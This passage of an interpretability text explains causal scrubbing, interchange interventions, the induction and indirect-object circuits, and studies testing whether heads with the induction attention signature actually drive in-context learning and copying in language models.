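$$h(x) \leftarrow h(x') \quad \text{where} \quad \varphi_h(x') = \varphi_h(x)$$

Here $\varphi_h(x)$ is the aspect of $x$ that supposedly matters to $h$. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its output can be replaced with its output on any input. For a previous-token head, the hypothesis is that only the preceding token matters. If "lamp" precedes "river" in the original text, the head's output at "river" can be replaced with its output at any position that follows "lamp" in any text. The researcher makes all the replacements together, and the model should still perform the behavior if the hypothesis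 is correct.

Researchers at Redwood Research, who developed the method, scored a hypothesis by how much of the loss it recovers. With $L$ for the average loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A hypothesis can score well because it rules out very little. For example, the hypothesis that everything in the network matters scores 100%, because the test replaces nothing. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis was specific enough that it could have failed.

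### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction checks whether a network responds to interventions as a simple algorithm would. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm returns 6. On the inputs 4, 5 and 9, its intermediate sum is 9. If she changes the intermediate sum in the first calculation to 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. She then runs the network on both sets of inputs and copies the activations that she thinks hold this sum from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network should also return 12. If those activations instead hold the sum of the last two numbers, it will return 1 + 14 = 15.

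This matched swap is an interchange intervention. If $A$ is the algorithm, $v$ is one of its variables, $h$ is the corresponding part of the network, and $b$ and $s$ are the two inputs, the test is whether

$$f\big(b;\,h \leftarrow h(s)\big) = A\big(b;\,v \leftarrow v(s)\big)$$

across many pairs of inputs and for every variable in the algorithm. An ablation predicts only that performance will fall, whereas an interchange intervention predicts a particular new answer, which a wrong account is less likely to get right by luck. The test still covers only the inputs the researcher tries and the algorithm she thought of.

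### The induction circuit, step by step

The two-head account of induction makes a separate claim about each step, and each can be written in terms of the heads' weights. Suppose "lamp river" appears early in a text and "lamp" appears again later. The previous-token head attends from "river" to the first "lamp" and writes a transformed copy of it. With $P$ for that head's output matrices ($W_O W_V$) and $e$ for a token's starting vector, the stream at "river" becomes

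$$x_{\text{river}} \approx e_{\text{river}} + P\,e_{\text{lamp}}$$

leaving out what other heads add. The induction head then compares its query at the second "lamp" with its key at "river". Before the model turns the comparisons into attention weights, the score is

$$(W_Q\, e_{\text{lamp}})^{\top} W_K\, x_{\text{river}} = \underbrace{e_{\text{lamp}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, e_{\text{river}}}_{\text{current token vs. attended token}} + \underbrace{e_{\text{lamp}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K P\, e_{\text{lamp}}}_{\text{current token vs. predecessor}}$$

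The first term compares "lamp" with "river", which does not help find a repeat. The second compares the current token with the predecessor that the earlier head recorded, and should be large when they match. The head then attends to "river" and adds $A\,W_O W_V\, e_{\text{river}}$ to the stream at the second "lamp", where $A$ is the attention weight. If the head's output matrices copy well, this raises the logit for "river".

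For the circuit to work on any text, the matrices in the second term must favor matches whatever the token is, and the output matrices must favor whichever token the head attends to. Olsson and colleagues checked this using the matrices' eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a matrix maps tokens to themselves. In the small attention-only models they had studied earlier, every induction head had both properties. A researcher can use weights like these to predict how a head will treat a text before running the model on it. The weights do not show how much of the head's contribution comes from this route, since other first-layer heads also write to the stream this head reads.

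Training experiments provide some evidence that the steps are separable. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) summarizes work by Aditya Singh and colleagues on a small model that learned to label handwritten characters from examples in its input. They artificially fixed some of the circuit's steps during training and observed how the loss curve changed. On that basis, they grouped the steps into three parts: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching queries to keys, and copying the answer to the output.

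### How much the two-head account explains

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the attention of both heads in two-layer attention-only models. He replaced each head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's contribution this recovered, where the contribution is the increase in loss when the head is ablated. Always attending exactly one token back recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token in the text recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row, so that "A B" finds an earlier "A B C" and copies "C", recovered another 10%. Roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution depended on attention that these rules do not describe.

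Scherlis also looked at the weights. The previous-token head copies token information into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's query and key matrices translate it back for comparison with the current token. Composition with the previous-token head mostly determines where the induction head attends. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing experiments measured how much the induction head depends on anything else, which Scherlis's attention test did not.

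The Redwood researchers used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer. They chose two induction heads and a previous-token head by their attention patterns, which is a behavioral criterion. They then measured the model's loss on web text, counting only predictions made right after tokens for which induction tends to predict better than statistics about which token usually follows. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the induction heads' outputs with those heads' outputs on other texts. They judged each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

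The researchers first tested the standard account, in which the induction heads' values come only from the attended token, their queries only from the current token, and their keys only from a previous-token head that always attends one token back. Tested separately, these three claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the gap in loss between the ablated and intact models. Tested together, they recovered 35%, leaving the loss at about 0.194. The researchers then expanded the account step by step.

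| What the hypothesis lets the induction heads use | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| 2. Also the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and preceding tokens | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| 3. Also the token two places back, for queries and keys | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| 4. Also the full, unsimplified attention of the previous-token head and three other heads | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
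| 5. Row 3, with those three other heads treated as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 6. Row 5, with a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The fourth hypothesis scores highest but explains less than the fifth and sixth, because it lets four heads do whatever they normally do. The fifth replaces some of that behavior with a description. The three heads other than the previous-token head often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, this has the same result as attending to the current token itself, so the researchers could treat these heads as if they always attended to the current token. The sixth adds exceptions for the previous-token head. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I", and on periods it attends to the current token more than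 usual.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, ran path patching on what appears to be the same model and got lower scores. Their version of the standard account explained 64.1% for values, 48.7% for queries and about 53% for keys, but only 28.2% for all three together. They included every token in the text and measured the absolute change in loss on each. The causal scrubbing scores used average loss, so tokens that the simplified model predicted better than the original could cancel those it predicted worse. This can make a hypothesis look more accurate than it is on individual tokens.

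When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, the total rose to 48.6%. Values improved to 86.2% and queries to 72.6%, but keys reached only 55.8%. They concluded that tokens before the immediate predecessor also help determine where the heads attend, which fits Scherlis's result on longer matches. Saanum (2025) likewise found that, for some induction heads, the tokens before a match help determine which of several possible places the head attends to.

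The two-head circuit exists in these models, and there is strong evidence that the induction heads depend on the earlier head. However, in a model with sixteen heads and no MLP blocks, the two-head description captures about a third of the induction heads' measured effect. A much longer description captures 89%, but the Redwood researchers did not consider it fully specific or fully understandable.

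### Other mechanisms with the same signature

A head can also show the induction signature without relying on a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they called pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the stream. An earlier head attends from the second "lamp" to the first and copies the first one's position vector to the second. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, "river".

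Both mechanisms would produce the same attention pattern and the same copying on repeated random tokens. The earlier head's information enters the induction head's keys, at "river", in the standard circuit, and its queries, at the second "lamp", in pointer arithmetic. Path patching should distinguish the two, since replacing the earlier head's contribution to the keys would break the standard circuit and leave pointer arithmetic intact. Models that keep positional information out of the residual stream, such as the small models described above, cannot use pointer arithmetic.

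A model can even do without the earlier head altogether. Olsson and colleagues built models in which each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The key at "river" now contains information about "lamp" from the start, so a single attention layer can do induction. This design is artificial, but it shows that induction requires a key that reflects the preceding token, and that a separate head is only one way to supply it.

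### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* is the best-known attempt to verify a circuit for a task in ordinary English. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences like the one about Tom's ring with the name that appears only once. The researchers generated examples by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

GPT-2 small is good at the task. Over 100,000 examples, its logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. It preferred the right name in 99.3% of examples, but gave that name an average probability of only 49% because other words can also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run of the task, so the model's measured reliability presumably depends on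 the prompts and on how success is defined.

A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that appear twice and outputting the one that is left. The researchers proposed that 26 attention heads implement this algorithm, and sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "Tom", attend to the first "Tom" and signal that the name is a repeat |
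| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "Tom" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "Tom", attend to the token after the first "Tom" and send the same signal by this other route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, read that signal and steer the name-mover heads away from "Tom" |
| Name-mover heads | Attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output |
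| Negative name-mover heads | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover heads | Copy the name only when the researchers ablate the regular name movers |

The researchers found the circuit by working backward from the output. First they looked for heads that affect the logits directly. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names, but only along the direct path to the logits. If the head normally helps to pick out "Anna", this should lower the logit difference. Only a few heads, all in late layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

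The researchers then looked at what these heads do. The first three, the name movers, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output favored that name, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vector for each name through the heads' output matrices, as if the head had attended to that name alone. The name was among the five most favored tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do the reverse, and their outputs disfavor the names they attend to. When the researchers flipped the sign of these heads' output matrices, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers guessed that these heads might hedge the model's predictions to limit its loss when it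 is wrong.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Anna" and not to "Tom". An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's values, keys or queries. The values seemed only to copy tokens, and "Anna" appears too early for its key to contain much about the task, so the researchers concentrated on the queries. They patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Patching lowered the logit difference for four heads, which they named the S-inhibition heads. They traced the rest of the circuit by repeating the procedure from each newly found class of heads.

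The researchers included a head in the circuit because altering a particular route changed the output, and only afterward looked at its attention pattern to label it. A search by signature would start with the attention pattern. Path patching therefore supports the claim that these heads matter and are connected in this way. The labels depend more on attention patterns and on follow-up tests, such as the copying test, that vary between classes of heads.

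The researchers set three criteria for the finished circuit. It is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when mean ablation removes everything else. It is complete if it contains all the heads that the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones.

Faithfulness is the easiest to satisfy. A circuit can reproduce the model's performance with only some of the heads that do the work, particularly when several heads do the same job. Completeness exposes this. If a circuit $C$ contains everything the full model $M$ uses, then removing the same heads $K$ from both should leave them performing alike. With $F$ for the average logit difference,

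$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K) \quad \text{for every subset } K \text{ of } C$$

A circuit that lacks an important duplicate head will fail for some $K$, because the full model can use the missing head and the circuit cannot. When testing minimality, removing one of two interchangeable heads may change nothing, so a fair test requires searching for a subset whose removal makes the remaining head matter.

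The 26-head circuit failed the hardest tests, but it met these criteria much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful. A good faithfulness score alone is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole mechanism.

The researchers also never intervened on MLP blocks when tracing the circuit. In early experiments, the model could still do the task after they knocked out any single MLP block except the first, but not after they knocked out all the later blocks at once. Those later blocks therefore contribute something that the circuit does not describe, and the researchers left identifying it to later work.

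## Do heads with the induction signature drive in-context learning?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn from its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model that has read "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" can answer "slow". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Later studies reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they used different criteria for choosing heads and different measures of in-context learning.

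### The original case

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their signature, but they thought the same heads also go beyond copying and complete looser patterns. To do this, a head would find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and predict something like what followed it. One head in their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, did this with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions in earlier lines. The head also passed the usual test on repeated random tokens.

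They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference. With $L_t$ for the average loss on token $t$,

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Much of the evidence was correlational. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss), and induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models showed neither change. The pattern held for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but something else may have caused both changes. The researchers suggested that models might be learning to combine layers in general at that point, which would make many mechanisms possible besides induction heads.

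The causal evidence came from small models of up to six layers. The jump also appeared in single-layer models with mixed keys, which can do induction without a second layer. When the researchers ablated heads in attention-only models, they found that almost all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLP blocks, because removing a head can disturb a later MLP block in ways that have little to do with the head's own role. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The claim about large models therefore rested mainly on correlations and on the similarity between their training curves and those of small models.

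### Ablations in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran ablations on two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score alone. In a footnote, they called the top-scoring heads "behavioural induction heads" and acknowledged that identifying a true induction head requires mechanistic verification.

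They replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with averages from unrelated text, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads in the same layers. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. They measured few-shot accuracy, or how often the model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples. In one task, the examples were four-letter sequences labeled "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. The model then had to label a new sequence. The table gives its accuracy on this task after ten examples; guessing would score about 50%.

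| What the researchers changed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Removed top 1% of heads by induction score | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Blocked the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Removed random 1% of heads | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Removed top 3% of heads by induction score | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Blocked the induction pattern in those heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |
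| Removed random 3% of heads | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Llama's drop of 31.6 percentage points was the largest from removing 1% of heads on any of these pattern tasks. The researchers found similar effects on ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit of seeing ten examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

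To block the induction pattern, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but prevented them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it usually did more. This experiment is better evidence than the ablations because it ties the damage to a particular attention pattern.

The blocking test does not show how the heads find those tokens or what they then write. When the model is about to answer, the current token is a colon, so the blocked tokens include the labels that followed earlier colons. Blocking them would disrupt a head that only used the labels to infer the task just as much as a head that copied them.

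### Function-vector heads

Two research groups had meanwhile found heads whose outputs seem to summarize the task in the prompt. Adding these outputs gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task even when its prompt contains no useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were seven from the open Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

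They used prefix matching, a behavioral criterion, to score induction heads and activation patching to score function-vector heads. For each task $t$, they recorded a head's average output $\bar h_t$ over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers within a prompt, so that it might read "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", and patched in the average. The score is how much this helps the model produce the correct answer $y$. With $\tilde p$ for the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ for the model's output for $y$,

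$$\text{FV score}(h) = f(\tilde p;\, h \leftarrow \bar h_t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Suppose the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the patch. The head then scores 0.15 on that prompt. Its overall score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt listed the top 2% of heads by each score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and shared 5% to 15% in the other five. Zero overlap means little in the smallest models, since 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is one head. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20.

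The scores were nonetheless correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. This makes a simple ablation misleading. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 10% with the highest induction scores (102 heads) will probably include many of the top 20 function-vector heads. Removing them may lower accuracy because the model loses its summary of the task, even if induction contributed nothing.

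Their first ablations did not correct for this. Few-shot accuracy fell most when they removed function-vector heads, less when they removed induction heads, and least when they removed random heads. The difference between the first two effects shrank as they removed more heads, which one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

They then repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial harm, and the gap between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

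### Two meanings of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt also measured something different from Olsson and colleagues. The token-loss difference measures how much a long text helps a model predict the next token, while few-shot accuracy measures whether the model can learn a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" could mean either. They chose the token-loss difference because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected the two measures to be correlated.

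Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads with the induction signature are often not the ones that drive in-context learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. The 2022 results had already hinted that the token-loss difference does not measure few-shot learning, since it settled at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so a measure that hardly changes with size is unlikely to be tracking that ability.

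Repetition in ordinary text explains much of the discrepancy. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context. A model can predict many of these tokens by copying. When the researchers measured the token-loss difference only at positions where copying could not give the right answer, the sudden jump early in training disappeared.

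Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of metric does not explain the disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations removed heads that were both induction heads and function-vector heads. This may partly explain it, but Crosbie and Shutova removed only the top 1% to 3% of heads. If function-vector heads in Llama-3-8B also score around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, the ablation would have left most of them in place.

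The tasks probably matter too. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the correct label nearly always appears in the examples, so a head that attends to the right label and copies it can supply the answer. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that is not in the prompt. Nobody has settled how much each factor contributes. Doing so would require running the protected ablation on Crosbie and Shutova's models and tasks.

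### Different functions as well as different criteria

The two scores measure different functions as well as using different criteria, so comparing them cannot show that causal tests find the important heads and signatures miss them. The function-vector score selects heads that help a model do few-shot tasks, and the ablations then measure performance on few-shot tasks. This gives it a large advantage over a score based on copying random tokens, even when the tasks used for scoring and testing are separate.

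A fair comparison of the criteria would apply them to the same function. For example, a researcher could choose one set of induction heads by attention and another by path patching, then ablate each set and measure the effect on copying. The function-vector score also does not meet the full mechanistic criterion. Patching shows that a head's output carries information about the task, but not how the head extracts that information from the examples or which later components use it.

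The study does support the narrower conclusion that, in models with more than a billion parameters, a high induction score is weak evidence that a head contributes to few-shot learning, unless the head also scores well on a test of that contribution.

### Heads that change role during training

The Pythia models come with saved checkpoints, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, then gradually lost them. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

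A head can therefore meet the behavioral criterion at one checkpoint and fail it later. This matters for the 2022 evidence, much of which concerned a short period early in training. Olsson and colleagues warned that their case was stronger for that period than for the fully trained model, since the mechanisms could change while the token-loss difference stayed constant.

Yin and Steinhardt offered two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that some heads learn first and then replace with a better one. Or these heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided among more tasks. The first explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have little to do with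 induction. Yin and Steinhardt favored the first explanation and suggested testing it by suppressing induction heads during training.

Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model but left out of its loss every token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair of tokens, which greatly weakened the training signal for induction. By the end of training, the model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at continuing repeated random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps, so the effect depended on which tokens were left out.

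The altered model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks in which a model has to generate the answer rather than find it in the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, the altered model did better than the normal one, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered for these tasks.

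This is good evidence that function-vector heads can form without the usual burst of strong induction heads, but not that they can form without any induction, since some remained. The main results also come from one training run of each kind, and both models did poorly on many of the tasks.

Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the altered model, six lowered the logit of the token they were supposed to copy, compared with two in the normal model. A ranking by prefix matching alone, such as Crosbie and Shutova's, considers only attention, so it cannot separate these six from heads that copy. The full 2022 definition would exclude the six.

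### Training a model to have the signature

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to encourage induction in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters by adding sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, to the training data. They initially placed one before about half of the natural texts, then reduced the rate to zero over the course of training. They compared these models with others trained on only natural text with the same amount of compute.

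At the two smaller sizes, the extra training on copying made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads. Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks barely changed at any size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text.

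Sabry and Belz then removed either the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer or an equal number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the simpler tasks.

| Model size | Natural text only: top induction heads removed | Natural text only: random heads removed | With copying practice: top induction heads removed | With copying practice: random heads removed |
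|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the models trained only on natural text depended more on their top induction heads than the models given early copying practice. The researchers distinguish a mechanism that has emerged from one that is "load-bearing", meaning the model's performance depends on it. They suspect that early copying practice produces several heads that can do the same work, so losing some of them reduces performance less.

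The distinction is useful, but the ablations are a rough test of it. Sabry and Belz selected the top 2% of heads in each layer, which apparently means one head per layer in models with 12 to 24 heads per layer. But many layers had no induction head. In the natural-text models, only 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive induction score at the smallest size, and only 12 of 30 at the largest. The ablations could also remove function-vector heads, so some of the damage may have come from losing those. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model suggests that the measurements are also noisy.

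### When the task is copying

Induction scores should be most informative when the task is to copy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested this by showing models 14-letter lists, each followed by a copy, and then a new list to reproduce. After recalling one letter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Removing a single head made little difference. So heads with the signature can matter a great deal in a model of this size, at least for reproducing a sequence in order.

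Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablated only the top-scoring induction head in each of eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Each model had to complete a copied sequence, and the top head was compared with 24 random heads from the same model. The top heads had induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98, so all eight had a strong induction signature.

The effect of removing these heads varied widely between models. In OPT-125M, the damage was 9.6 standard deviations above the average for random heads, compared with 4.3 in Pythia-160M and 2.1 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from that of removing a random head. Across the eight models, those with higher top scores tended to benefit more from context, but with so few models the correlation (0.57) could easily be due to chance.

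Saldaña Ulloa also found that ablating the MLP block in the same layer often did as much damage as ablating the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP block lowered the copying measure by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. Zeroing out an entire block can disrupt a model in many ways, so this result does not mean that the MLP block does the copying.

GPT-2 models may still use induction heads to copy, despite the weak results. GPT-2 small has several heads with high induction scores, and if one is removed, the others may be enough. Testing that would require removing them together.

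## How often do signatures and causal tests pick out different components?

A signature can pick out heads that the model's output does not depend on and miss heads that it does depend on. Researchers measure how often this happens by scoring the same components using both signatures and causal tests and comparing the results.

### How researchers measure disagreement

Overlap is the simplest measure. A researcher lists the top $k$ heads by each score and counts the heads that appear on both lists. Unrelated lists will share some heads by chance. In a model with $N$ heads, the expected number is

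$$\text{chance overlap} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

Two unrelated top-20 lists from 1,024 heads share 20 × 20 / 1,024, or about 0.4 heads on average. They share no heads about 67% of the time, one head 27% of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time. No overlap is therefore the most likely result for unrelated scores, and it does not show that the scores are negatively related. An overlap of three is good evidence that the scores are related, even though 17 of the 20 heads on each list differ.

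Bayram's percentages for retrieval heads are the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. This gives a lower figure than dividing by the length of one list. For example, two top-20 lists that share ten heads overlap by 33% rather than 50%.

Spearman's rank correlation uses every head in the model. With $d_i$ for the difference between head $i$'s two ranks,

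$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Most heads contribute little to any one task, so their causal scores are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. This noise can hide agreement about the heads that matter. If two scores ranked the same 20 of 1,024 heads at the top, in the same order, and ranked the other 1,004 independently, $\rho$ would be only about 0.06. Scores can also be correlated even when their top lists share few or no heads, as was the case for Yin and Steinhardt's induction and function-vector scores.

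A third approach, used by Crosbie and Shutova, is to ablate the heads that show the signature and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads. This can reveal heads that show the signature but have no causal effect. To find heads that matter despite lacking the signature, a researcher has to intervene on the remaining heads too, which takes many more runs. Some apparent disagreements are errors in the causal test, for instance when a backup component hides the effect of an ablation.

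### Two scores for the same function

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, made the cleanest comparison, because their signatures and causal tests target the same functions. They studied two ways a model can copy text. It can copy one token at a time, as in ordinary induction, or a whole word or name that spans several tokens, which they call a concept. They looked for heads that do each kind of copying in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

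For the causal score, they ran each model on a random sequence that repeats, then again with the first copy replaced by other tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then patched each head's output from the first run into the second, at the position just before the item to be copied. As with the function-vector score, a head's score is how much the patch raises the probability of a target token on average.

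The target is the next random token for token copying, and the second token of a word, two positions ahead, for concept copying. For example, the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", so the researchers patched a head just before "w" and measured the probability of "ax". They reasoned that a head that promotes a later part of a word is probably carrying the whole word.

The signatures are attention patterns at the same point in the text. When a model is about to copy "windowpane" (tokens "window", "p" and "ane"), a token-copying head should attend to "window" and a concept-copying head to "ane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. The researchers weighted attention by the size of what the head reads from each token, which discounts attention to unimportant tokens.

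In Llama-2-7b, causal scores for token copying correlated with attention to the next token at $r$ = 0.63, and causal scores for concept copying correlated with attention to the end of the word at $r$ = 0.44. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in the token-copying scores and 19% in the concept-copying scores ($r^2$). Both correlations were statistically significant in all four models, although the researchers described the plots as noisy.

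This level of agreement is enough to shortlist heads by their attention and to describe where copying heads attend on average, but not to show that a particular head with the right attention pattern does the copying. Some heads also fit both descriptions. For example, head 11.2 has the third-highest token-copying score in Llama-2-7b, but it also attends to "ane" when the model copies "windowpane".

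The concept-copying correlation may understate the real agreement. The causal effects were tiny, which makes random error matter more, and random error tends to lower a correlation. The highest score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, meaning the patch raised the target's probability by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the second-highest score was roughly a tenth of that.

Feucht and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the two kinds of head do different jobs. They gave each model a list of ten items, followed by a second list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of those items, and asked for the second list's last entry. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the top token-copying heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Ablating the top concept-copying heads damaged those three tasks but left exact copying intact.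 The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads can do this alone.

With 32 token-copying heads ablated, the model began to paraphrase text it had been copying exactly. It turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

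Patching gave further evidence that the concept-copying heads carry meaning. The researchers took the outputs of 80 of these heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to write the first prompt's word in Chinese.

The separation was less clean in two of the models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept-copying heads also hurt nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token-copying heads also hurt performance on the meaning-based tasks. The researchers had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggested that the two functions might be partly fused in that model, which was trained on far less text than the others.

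The researchers chose the heads for these ablations by causal score. The results therefore support the causal ranking but do not show how well the same experiment would work with heads chosen by attention.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison in models that read both text and images. The aim was to find heads whose attention shows which passage or picture supports an answer. One score measured how much each head attends to the evidence, and the other measured how much that attention falls when unrelated material replaces the evidence. The second score involves intervening on the input, not the head, so it does not measure the head's causal effect on the model's answer.

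In Qwen3-VL-30B, the eight heads chosen by each method located supporting text about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.595 and 0.596. For images, the heads chosen by intervention did better, scoring 0.776 against 0.712 for those chosen by attention. Attention alone may therefore be adequate for choosing heads for one kind of input but less so for another, even within the same model.

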